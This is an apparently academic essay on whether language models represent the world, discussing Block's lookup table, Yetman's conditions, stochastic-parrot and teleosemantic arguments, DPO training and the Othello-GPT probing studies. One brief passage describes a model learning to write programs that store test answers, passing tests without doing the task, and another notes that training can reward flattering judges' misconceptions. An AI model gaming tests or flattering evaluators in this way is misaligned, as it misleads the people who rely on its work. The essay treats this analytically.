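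Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. His games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Block objects to how the machine gets from question to answer, rather than to copying as such. He adds that an identical machine that came together by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. A causal theorist, by contrast, would care that the machine arose by accident.

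*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept for the machine as Block describes it, since every answer it gives within the hour is sensible. It is more plausible for real systems, because any table that someone could actually build would have gaps that the right questions might expose.

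Even good answers to unexpected questions leave some doubt about how a system produced them. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home by a memorized route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she gets there. She may have used a map, or tried every road in turn, or had a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere nearby. Failing to get there would not have shown that she lacked a map, because roadworks can stop even a driver with a perfect one. Yetman concludes that no behaviour by itself shows whether a system has representations, and that researchers also have to examine a model's internal states.

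### From carrying information to robust behaviour

A stored answer carries information too, so memorization counts against representation only if representation also requires reasoning that holds up in new cases. Suppose someone can recite "the shop shuts at six" but, at half past six, has no idea whether it is open. They remember the sentence, but nothing in their behaviour suggests that they have a belief about the shop. A model that could only return stored answers would likewise show no sign of having beliefs about anything.

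Memorization threatens the claim that language models represent the world when a model recalls answers instead of reasoning its way to them. It is much less of a threat when the model reasons from facts it has memorized. Most people have memorized that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and they can combine this with other facts to work out, say, where to find the Australian parliament.

Yetman's account makes the requirement more exact. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

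1. Information: R carries information about z, so that the mutual information I(R; z) is greater than 0.
2. Exploitability: S can use that information.
3. Behaviour: using it enables S to behave robustly in ways that relate to z.
4. Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto illustrates all four. It carries information about the streets, and a traveller can use it to navigate. If the traveller could only use it to mop up spilled milk, the information would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because the traveller's use of the map has nothing to do with ink.

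Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances would not disrupt it, including changes that never happen. A traveller with a map can get from any part of the city to any other, not only along one practised route. Yetman thinks explaining this flexibility is the main reason to talk about representations. A squirrel may reach a bird feeder by a different sequence of movements every time, and a purely physical account would need a separate explanation for each. The claim that the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it explains them all.

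Robust behaviour does not have to be successful. Suppose a traveller always holds a map the wrong way round, with its compass rose opposite to the real compass. They will reliably get lost, in a way that depends on what the map shows. Yetman points out that it would be absurd to say they have no map. The same representation can produce success or failure depending on the procedure that uses it, although some philosophers tie representation to success. So a model that gives wrong answers in a consistent pattern may still represent the thing it is wrong about.

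Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation, but not that they are necessary. A model that failed the third condition would therefore lack one good ground for being credited with representations, but it might still have them. To show that it has none, the skeptic needs the stronger claim that nothing counts as a representation unless it supports robust reasoning. Yetman also leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text, so meeting all four conditions would not by itself show that a model represents the world.

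### Why no model can be a complete table

Simple arithmetic rules out the idea that a language model is a version of Block's machine. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Take 50,000 as a round figure and consider only prompts of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence. Any of the 50,000 tokens could fill each of the 20 positions, so the number of possible prompts is

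50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93 ≈ 10^94

Millière and Buckner estimate that large models have between 10^10 and 10^12 weights. Even a model with 10^12 weights would have to store the answers to about 10^82 prompts in each weight if it answered every prompt from memory. Wolfram also concludes that a model could not memorize every answer, because there are too many possible word sequences. The 40,000 or so words in common use can form about 60 trillion three-word sequences, while a crawl of the web contains a few hundred billion words, and the possible 20-word sequences outnumber the particles in the universe.

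Most of these strings are gibberish, but even a table that left out the gibberish would become unmanageably large once prompts were longer than about a sentence. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. On that assumption, a table of replies to single sentences would need 10^15 entries, only a thousand times the number of weights in a very large model. A table for two-sentence prompts would need 10^30 entries, and one for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would need 10^1500.

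This doesn't affect Block's argument, which requires only a machine that is possible in principle. The arithmetic is a bigger problem for skeptics about real models. Yetman notes that Bender and Koller made a similar point in 2020, when they wrote that a language model would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to handle unfamiliar inputs. They therefore expected models to fail. But as models get better at handling unfamiliar inputs, the same premise increasingly suggests that they are doing something other than looking up answers.

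### The skeptic's better version

The counting argument shows that a model cannot have stored a reply to *every* prompt. It may still have stored replies to the questions people actually ask, which is why researchers worry about data contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Researchers can measure how much text models store, and those measurements appear later, with the tests that use altered problems.

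The argument also doesn't rule out heuristics, because storing rules takes far less space than storing cases. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes a model that predicts each token from the few before it. If the model has a separate entry for every sequence, the number of weights it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If it instead gives every token a vector and combines the vectors, the number grows only in proportion to the length. This simple model avoids the exponential growth, but few people would say that it knows anything about the world.

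In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Block observed that real people misread, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a fairly small stock of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's. A modern skeptic can add that a model may learn far more tricks in training than any programmer could write.

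Language models do learn some tricks. Yetman describes a 2019 finding by McCoy and colleagues about BERT, an early language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made out of its words. The rule does well on many ordinary test sets, but under it "the dog chased the cat" also implies "the cat chased the dog". BERT failed on sentences chosen to break the rule.

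Yetman argues that whether BERT's behaviour was robust depends on the task. It was robust across the ordinary test sets but not across language in general, just as Maha's right turns work in one neighbourhood but not in another city. This seems correct, and it means that a model can rely on heuristics and still have representations. For example, an activation that tracks which words two sentences share, and that BERT uses to produce its answer, might meet all four conditions for representing *shared words*.

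Yetman replies similarly to the suggestion that models retrieve answers approximately, by matching a new input to similar old ones. A translation program might sort words by pairs of letters and so translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" as *chaton*, the French for "kitten". Yetman argues that the program must then represent the letter pairs. It probably does, but someone who doubts that models represent the world can accept this, because the program could represent the spelling of "kitty" without representing kittens.

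A stronger version of the skeptic's argument is that models represent patterns in text and use a huge number of rules about these patterns to produce answers that look like knowledge of the world. To refute it, researchers would have to show that a model's answers stay correct when the wording changes but the facts don't, and that they change when a small edit to the wording changes the facts. They would also have to look inside the model to check whether a more complex rule about wording explains the result.

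Whether a model relies on memorization may differ from task to task. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a single model can contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from stored fragments and word statistics to compact general procedures. They recommend asking which of these the model uses on a given task. That question is unusually easy to study in small models trained on modular addition and on the board game Othello.

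### People who memorize and machines that reason differently

People also rely on rote memory and rules of thumb. Most adults remember the answer to 7 × 8 rather than calculating it, and nobody concludes that they don't represent numbers. If memorization ruled out representation wherever it occurred, much of human thought would not involve representation either.

A skeptic can answer that an adult who forgot 7 × 8 could add up seven eights, and would object if someone insisted that the product was 54, so the adult can do more than recall the answer. This is a fair answer, but the skeptic then has to show that the model has only stored answers and narrow rules for the task in question. That is harder than showing that models memorize a lot, which everyone accepts.

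Block takes care that the reasoning condition does not favour minds like ours. He imagines Martians who behave as we do, and whose films and journals we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different. Denying that they are intelligent would, he says, be "crude human chauvinism". His argument excludes one very simple kind of processing without requiring any particular alternative, though he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that his machine lacks.

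Fodor's version of the condition is more vulnerable to this worry because it requires internal states to interact in the patterns people ordinarily use to explain one another's behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models, unlike people, run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel, so a model might reliably reach the right answer in a way that no person would. Yetman's condition allows for this because it requires robust behaviour but not human reasoning. That seems the better requirement for deciding whether a model represents the world at all, rather than whether it has beliefs like ours.

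Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model that fails may still have representations, but ones that are extremely complex and sensitive to context. That may sometimes be true, but if every failure can be explained this way, no failure could count against the claim that a model has representations. Anyone who claims that a model represents the streets of a city should therefore say beforehand which changes should not stop it from answering correctly, such as a closed road or an unfamiliar starting point.

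## The stochastic parrots argument and the function it requires

Some skeptics hold that a model could find a way around every closed road in a city and still represent none of its streets. Their stochastic parrots argument depends on why the model has its internal states. They argue that training kept those states because they helped to predict text, so predicting text is their only function. On this view, a state that does not have the function of tracking streets cannot be right or wrong about them.

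People also use "stochastic parrot" for other complaints. The online essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes much of the confusion to the lack of a clear definition, since the critique fails on some readings but still holds on others.

### What the 2021 paper claimed and what Bender argues now

Bender and Gebru mainly asked whether language models had to keep getting bigger. Larger models use more energy, cost so much that fewer groups can work on them, and draw researchers away from cheaper approaches. They can also harm people, and the passage on parrots explains one way this happens. To make sense of a text, readers form a picture of its author's beliefs and intentions. They do this even when a program produced the text, so they may trust a statement for which nobody is accountable. Machine translation had already caused harm in this way when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian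 man after software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them".

The paper also argues that generated text does not rest on any model of the world because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". The function version of the argument similarly infers what the model must lack from what training left out. That inference needs support, because Othello-GPT, a small model, developed internal states that track the board in the game Othello even though its training data contained only lists of moves.

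In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) takes much the same view of today's chatbots. They are more complex than ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, but "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". Users imagine a mind behind the words, as ELIZA's users did. Bender suggests that researchers who report that a model reasons may be misreading a system that models which word forms occur where and repeatedly outputs likely next words.

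That description fits the models of 2021 better than current chatbots. After post-training, a model may give a helpful answer where ordinary text would probably continue differently. Bender mentions this training in the same article, as an example of the human labour behind AI products. Post-training also matters for the function argument, whose premise is that training rewards only prediction.

### Functions that come from selection

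The argument depends on a theory of what functions are. According to the selected-effects theory, the dominant one in the philosophy of biology, a thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but their function is pumping because that is how past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. A damaged heart that can no longer pump still has that function, which is why we can say it is failing. Teleosemantics explains mistaken representations in the same way.

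Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the theory covers learning within one lifetime as well as selection over millions of years, if the learning works like selection and keeps what succeeds.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both built theories of content on selected effects, but they disagreed about what the toad's perceptual states represent. Suppose a toad snaps at a small dark pellet that someone has flicked past it. For Neander, the toad's state has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. The pellet is one of those, so the toad perceived it correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food. Millikan looked at how the rest of the toad uses the state. Snapping benefits the toad only when it catches food, so in her view the state represents food, and the toad has made a mistake.

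Language models raise a similar question. Their internal states respond to words, but a response may succeed only when something beyond the words is true. A follower of Neander could say that the states are about the patterns of text that trigger them. A follower of Millikan would ask what had to be true for the responses to succeed, and that may sometimes be a fact about the world.

### How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

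The rule for changing a single weight w shows why Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly, and η is the step size, a small number. If the weight is 0.50, the derivative is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. With a derivative of −2, it would be 0.52. So the weight has its present value because of its effect on the error, which is the kind of explanation the selected-effects theory requires.

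Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in a direction that should lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because both processes have a clear sense in which there is a goal and normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right, since the theory is about why a trait persists, not how it first arose.

A more awkward difference between training and natural selection is that selection works on populations, in which some variants leave more copies than others. Ordinary training adjusts one model, and nothing reproduces, so anyone who ties functions to reproduction will find the comparison weak. A model in training is more like a single animal learning from its successes and failures. The comparison therefore works best on theories that allow functions to be acquired through learning.

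A language model's supposed representations are temporary activations, while gradient descent acts on its weights. An activation can still have a function because of the weights that produce it, just as a toad's perceptual state can have a function because of the genes that build its visual system. Natural selection preserved those genes, though each perceptual state lasts only a moment.

Cojocariu (2026) denies in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that language models have a genuine connection to the world, but even he accepts that training involves real selection. He questions what it selects for. In pre-training, the loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.8 has a loss of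 0.22. If the text had wrongly said "Sydney", the same formula would have favoured "Sydney", because it measures a match with the text and contains nothing about Australia.

### The same argument applied to people and toads

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the argument proves too much, because human thinking also involves a lot of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar point in a 2022 tweet: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

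Bender thinks the tweet was trying to play down a description that undermined Altman's claims about OpenAI. She sees it as relying on the idea that the brain is a computer, which is a metaphor and may not last. Earlier writers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, a piano and telephone wiring. This is a fair answer to the tweet. People do learn statistical patterns, but that doesn't mean they do nothing else. In any case, the function argument is about what selection rewards, not whether a system recognizes patterns.

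A comparison with natural selection strengthens the reply without assuming that brains are computers. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring. If a state could have only the function that selection rewards directly, the toad's perceptual states would have the function of producing more toads, and would not be about food or small dark things. So the fact that pre-training rewards only prediction doesn't show that the model's states have no other function.

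The skeptic can answer that the toad's states lead to more offspring *by* tracking prey. That is true, but a model's states might also lead to better predictions by tracking the world. The skeptic now has to show that they don't, and cannot do so by citing the training objective alone.

### Tracking the world as a means to prediction

Goldstein and Levinstein think that some states do improve prediction in this way. They suggest that a model that has to predict the words of a physics textbook would benefit from some grasp of physics. A simpler example is the text "The train left at 9:40 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at". A model with an internal state that tracks the time can predict "11:05" even if that sentence was not in its training data.

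Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two levels of function. A language model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and it succeeds when its prediction matches the token that actually comes next. Its *ultimate* functions are what it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a situation accurately or solving a practical problem, and success at these can depend on the world. Similarly, the heart's proximate function is to pump blood, and its ultimate function is to keep the animal alive.

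Coelho Mollo and Millière introduce ultimate functions as goals that the model "is tasked with achieving", which could simply mean what its makers want from it. On that reading, spreadsheets would have ultimate functions too. On a selected-effects theory, an ultimate function must also explain why training kept the states in question.

Their argument from pre-training tries to supply this explanation. There are far more possible descriptions than situations to describe. If a body of text states 1,000 facts in 200 different ways each, a model could store all 200,000 sentences separately, or it could store the 1,000 facts and the 200 ways of wording them, for a total of 1,200 items. The second method uses much less of the model's capacity and also handles combinations of fact and wording that never appeared in the text.

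Coelho Mollo and Millière support the argument with a mathematical result that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit. Better predictions therefore mean a shorter code. They argue that where a structured part of the world produced the text, the shortest code will separate out the text's causes.

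This makes it likely that training sometimes favours states that track the world, but it doesn't show that training did so in a given case. Training may produce many narrow rules instead of the most compact solution. The best compression of human writing would also have to capture things that are true only of the writing. A good predictor of web text must sometimes predict the false claim that goldfish forget everything within seconds, because people often write it. A state that tracks this belief reduces the loss without tracking anything about goldfish.

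Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that pre-training establishes functions of this kind only in some domains. Their clearest cases are games, where fixed rules determine which moves can come next. In their 2026 summary of the paper, they still call this the more tentative of their two arguments. A physics textbook is a less clear case. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a grasp of physics *would* help, but this leaves open whether training selected one. If functions are based on history, we need to know what happened in training as well as what would have been useful.

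### Abilities that nobody planned

Goldstein and Levinstein also point to abilities that nobody trained the model to have. GPT-3 could perform some new tasks after a few examples in its prompt, and later models solved harder problems when prompted to reason step by step. These abilities are evidence against the claim that a model can only repeat fragments of its training text. But the function condition concerns why a model has an ability, and the fact that nobody planned the ability does not explain this.

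Doctors find the sound of the heart useful for diagnosing disease, but making that sound is not the heart's function, because it is not why hearts exist. An ability can be a by-product in the same way. If a state arose by accident and training never favoured it for what it tracks, then tracking is not its function, however useful the state turns out to be.

However, selection can produce a function that nobody planned, as it did with the toad's visual system. The web contains many glossaries, tables and worked exercises in which each entry follows the pattern of the earlier ones. A model that can pick up a pattern from a few examples will predict such pages better, so gradient descent would tend to favour that ability whether or not an engineer thought of it. The same applies to writing computer code, since web pages contain a lot of it.

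So whether an unplanned ability is a function depends on whether it helped during training. The reply is also in tension with the point that tracking the world can be a means to prediction, because if it was, training did select for it. A teleosemantic theorist has less reason to credit the states behind an ability with content if that ability had nothing to do with training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest a way for functions to arise after training. They describe pre-training as learning how to learn, and they cite research in which models appear to run something like an optimization process on the examples in a prompt. If the examples pair colour names with the colours' numerical coordinates, success depends on what the colours are like, and the process may favour activations that help the model succeed. This is doubtful as an account of function, because selected effects explain why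 something persists, and these activations disappear once the model has finished with the prompt.

### What structured internal states add

Finally, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that researchers have looked inside models and found organized internal states, which we would not expect to find in a stochastic parrot. These findings are important evidence about whether the states carry information and affect what a model does. They are less direct evidence about function, because function depends on how a state arose, and an experiment on a trained model shows only what the state does now. A duplicate of the model that formed by chance would give the same results despite its different history.

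Still, biologists often infer function from structure. Nobody watched the eye evolve, but an organ so complex and so well suited to forming images is very unlikely to be an accident. Similarly, if a state is intricate, tracks some feature reliably and lowers prediction error when the model uses it, the obvious explanation is that training selected it for doing so.

The inference is weaker about *what* the state has the function of tracking. In a game, the position on the board follows from the sequence of moves, so a state that tracks one also carries information about the other. A human concept may not fit the state at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or fully "alien", because its training and its conditions of success are so unlike ours. On Neander's theory, the human concept *fly* does not fit any of a toad's states,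 because toads distinguish small dark moving things from everything else.

### The argument from post-training

The limits of pre-training would matter less if later training rewarded accuracy directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this their most straightforward argument. Human judges often rate a chatbot's answers partly for truth, which depends on the world and not only on which words usually follow which.

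Their example uses direct preference optimization, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each prompt, a judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. In the example, the judges consider nothing but factual accuracy. The loss for one pair of answers is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

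The preferred answer is a, and the rejected one is b. The model currently gives answer a to the prompt with probability π(a), and a frozen copy of the model, saved before this training began, gives it with probability π₀(a). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. A higher value of the positive number β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

In a hypothetical example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The frozen copy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.6, perhaps because people write about Sydney more often. The judges prefer "Canberra", and β is 0.5.

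- At the start the model matches the frozen copy, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.
- After some training the model gives "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. The ratios are now 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69. The difference is 1.39, which β halves to 0.69. Since σ(0.69) ≈ 0.67, the loss has fallen to about 0.41.
- If the judges had preferred "Sydney", these same new probabilities would have given a loss of about 1.10, and training would have pushed the model the other way.

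A single pair shows very little, because training on it could just make "Canberra" more likely after "Australia". The argument depends on training with many varied pairs. Internal states that carry information about the subject would then help the model with many questions, and training would keep them for that reason. The model may still give false answers after training, just as a heart may fail to pump. Coelho Mollo and Millière also restrict the conclusion to subjects on which the judges cared about accuracy. A chatbot might therefore have states whose function is to track facts about medicine but none whose function is to track facts about fish.

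The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that such training is fairly marginal. Pre-training produces most of a model's impressive abilities, so it would be odd if this last step determined whether the model represents the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since simple animals can have states with content and a complex system could give impressive results without any.

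Some of the oddity remains, since post-training might give an activation a content it previously lacked while leaving the activation almost unchanged. But biological structures can also change function while staying much the same. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary raised a different problem. Engineers tune industrial controllers, such as those that keep an oven at a steady temperature, until they work, so a controller's internal states would meet the same standard. That may be acceptable, since a controller's state could have the function of tracking temperature, which would make it a very simple representation. But the example suggests that having the right function is far from enough for the richer abilities people have in mind when they argue about chatbots.

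### Whether training selects for facts or for people's beliefs

The preference formula doesn't refer to Australia either. The facts enter only through the judges' choice. If all the judges had believed Sydney was the capital, the same procedure would have trained the model to say so.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues on such grounds that teleosemantics does not give the result its supporters want. On its account, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning (further training after pre-training) redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and annotators' judgments. The models therefore represent something, but not the world that the beliefs are about. The paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least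 where understanding is concerned, without having states directed at the world, so it does not conclude that the models lack understanding.

One answer is that distant things always affect selection through nearer ones. A fly affects a toad's survival only through the toad's digestion, but nobody concludes that the toad represents the contents of its stomach. Similarly, if a judge has just looked up the capital in an almanac, the reward depends on the fact through the judge's belief.

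But a toad that mistakes a pellet for a fly gets no nourishment, whereas a model that convinces the judges with a false answer gets the same reward as for a true one. Suppose the judges pick the wrong answer in 100 out of 1,000 pairs. If these errors are random, a model that tracks the facts will agree with the judges 90% of the time and cannot do better. If the errors come from shared misconceptions, a model that tracks the judges' beliefs can agree with them every time, so training would favour it over one that tracks the facts. The claim about human beliefs is therefore most convincing where people make the same mistakes or reward flattery, and much less convincing where their errors are random.

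Cojocariu thinks the problem goes deeper than mistakes. When natural selection shaped the frog, the frog's states were tested against the same world they were about, and the animal that had those states was the one that ate or went hungry. When a chatbot is trained, only the judges are in contact with the world. A judge reads some text, compares it with beliefs that come from experience, and scores it. Cojocariu concludes that the model has no link of its own to the world and relies on the judges' link.

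When a dog is trained to search for explosives, its reward also depends on someone else's knowledge, because the trainer knows where the sample is and decides when to give a treat. Yet the dog's response to the smell plainly acquires the function of detecting explosives. A state can therefore be about the world even if its standard of success comes from someone else. Cojocariu could reply that the dog, unlike the model, can smell the explosive. That difference is real, but it belongs to the sensory grounding argument and isn't a separate objection about function.

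Cojocariu emphasizes this difference. When a fly leaves a frog's field of view, the frog's detector stops firing, but a language model's states follow text about the world rather than the world itself. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. "Outside" soon means something different to the settlers, because going out without protection would kill them. The model keeps recommending a walk in the fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

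The story is weaker evidence against the claim that language models represent the world than it seems. Someone who had just woken from a long sleep on the journey might give the same bad advice, and we would say they had a false belief about their surroundings. Advice can be out of date only if it is about something. A prompt can also give a model new information without retraining, for example that the user lives under a dome on Mars. The story does show how much a text-only model depends on people to report changes.

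### Rewards from software tests and proof checkers

Both objections assume that human opinion decides what training rewards, but in some post-training it does not. Developers have models write programs, then run them and reward the ones that pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on such automatic rewards to train its R1 model, released in 2025. In mathematics, the reward can come from a proof checker, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules.

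Suppose that a model has to write a program that sorts lists. One test gives the program the list 3, 1, 2 and requires it to return 1, 2, 3. If the program crashes, the model gets no reward, even if every expert who read the program expected it to work and the model explained it convincingly. The reward depends on what the program does when a computer runs it, so it is hard to maintain that training directs the model's states only towards human beliefs. This kind of training supplies exactly the information that was missing in Bender and Koller's example, where a model learned from Java code without any record of what the programs did.

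People still write the tests and decide what counts as sorting, so part of the standard comes from them, but they do not decide whether a given program meets it. In this respect the tests are more like the toad's meal than a judge's opinion, although the model may receive only a pass or a fail from the computer.

A program can also pass tests without doing the task. If the tests use only two lists, it can store the two correct answers, and a model that learns to write such programs has states that track the tests rather than the task. This is less likely with a proof checker, which examines every step, though someone may still have stated the wrong theorem.

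These rewards strengthen the case for internal states about programs and mathematics much more than the case for states about cats or Paris. Automatic tests can't settle most questions people ask chatbots, such as why a war began or whether a friend is angry. For those questions, training still depends largely on the judgment of people, or of other models that learned from people.

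## Experiments on small models trained in worlds that are fully known

Finding out what a chatbot's activations track is hard, partly because nobody knows everything its training text contained or which facts shaped that text. Some researchers avoid this problem by building a small artificial world. They choose its rules, generate many sequences from it, train a model only to predict the next symbol, and then look for a representation of that world in the model's activations. Because they know the true state of the world at every step, they can check whether the activations match it and work out what the model should predict if they edit those activations. They also know which sequences were not in the training data, so they can test for memorization much more strictly.

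### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Remembering where each player has moved is therefore not enough to work out which moves are legal, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

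Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model was not shown the board or told the rules, or even that C4 is next to C3. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. In new games, the top choice of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The championship version's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network's was illegal 93.29% of the time.

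Othello has far too many possible games for the model to store, but it could have relied on stored games that closely matched the new ones. Li and colleagues therefore trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. In the test games, only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Some of the same positions may have appeared in its training data, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, but none of the test sequences had. Memorized games therefore can't explain the result, though the model could still have been using many narrow rules.

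To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, which are small separate classifiers trained to read a feature off a model's activations. Their best probe labeled each square as black, white or empty and was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares with an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from training.

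To check that the model used this information, they also edited its activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They then let the model continue from there and compared its most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as mistakes both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the model averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

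The impossible positions are the best evidence that Othello-GPT meets the reasoning condition. No training game could have taught it which moves are legal in those positions, so a model that only matched lists of moves with stored answers would have had no answer stored for them.

The evidence for the function condition is indirect. Training rewarded good predictions, and editing the model's internal board state changes its predictions, so training probably kept that state because it tracks the board. The causal condition hardly applies, because a computer generated the random games and there was no physical board for the model to be connected to.

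### A simpler code for the board

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because linear probes, which only add up activations with fixed weights, got more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes did poorly because of the categories they were trained to predict. Othello-GPT mainly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

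This code suits the task because the rules are the same for both players, so a model that encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same computation on every turn. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board much more simply, by adding a vector to the activations in each layer. The model then made an average of 0.10 mistakes when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the edit.

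The result is a mild example of Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. Someone who used a linear probe to test only for black and white might have concluded that the model did not represent the board at all.

The board state does not explain everything Othello-GPT does, however. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state. Late in a game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Edits to the model's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, so the model seems to use both the board state and a shortcut.

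### A board built from narrow rules

The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined how OthelloGPT works out the board and then the moves. Under one rule, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the model leans towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct it.

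The model finds legal moves using rules carried out by neurons that respond to particular arrangements of discs. There are 1,036 arrangements that make some move legal, and neurons in three of the layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. Switching these neurons off in the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that several rules usually support the same move. The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm, but they thought it more likely that the model relies entirely on the rules.

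A person following a game would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it has eight layers and would need one for each of up to 60 moves. A large set of rules that work in parallel may be close to the best such a network can do.

Othello-GPT seems to use heuristics to represent the world, whereas the skeptic's better version of the memorization argument treated them as an alternative to representing it. Some of the model's rules work out the state of the board, and others use the result. Whether this satisfies the reasoning condition depends on how strict the condition is. Yetman's version requires robust behaviour, which the model shows even on impossible boards. Someone who also requires a compact general procedure could say that the model fails the condition, and point out that a short program for Othello would make no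 illegal moves.

### Weaker edits in simpler games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board and that the learned features are very similar across models.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, also reproduced the edits and then changed the game's rules. In the table, a score of 1 for reading the board means a linear probe made no mistakes, and 0 means it did no better than always guessing the most common state of each square. The score for edits runs from −1, if the model's predictions still fit the original board, to +1, if they fit the edited one.

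| Rules | Reading the board from the list of moves | Reading the board from the trained model | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| A disc can go next to any disc of the player's own colour | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| The same, but discs never change colour | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, but discs never change colour | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 |

Every change made the game simpler and the edits less effective, although the board remained easy to read. Under the rules in the last row, every game produces the same checkerboard pattern, so the colour of a disc depends only on its square. A probe can read the board perfectly even from an untrained network. The model's predictions never require a separate record of colour, so an edit appears to have nothing to change.

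The third row is more puzzling, because colour still affects which moves are legal. Brodjian and colleagues could edit that model, but only with a different method that they fitted to a single moment in the game.

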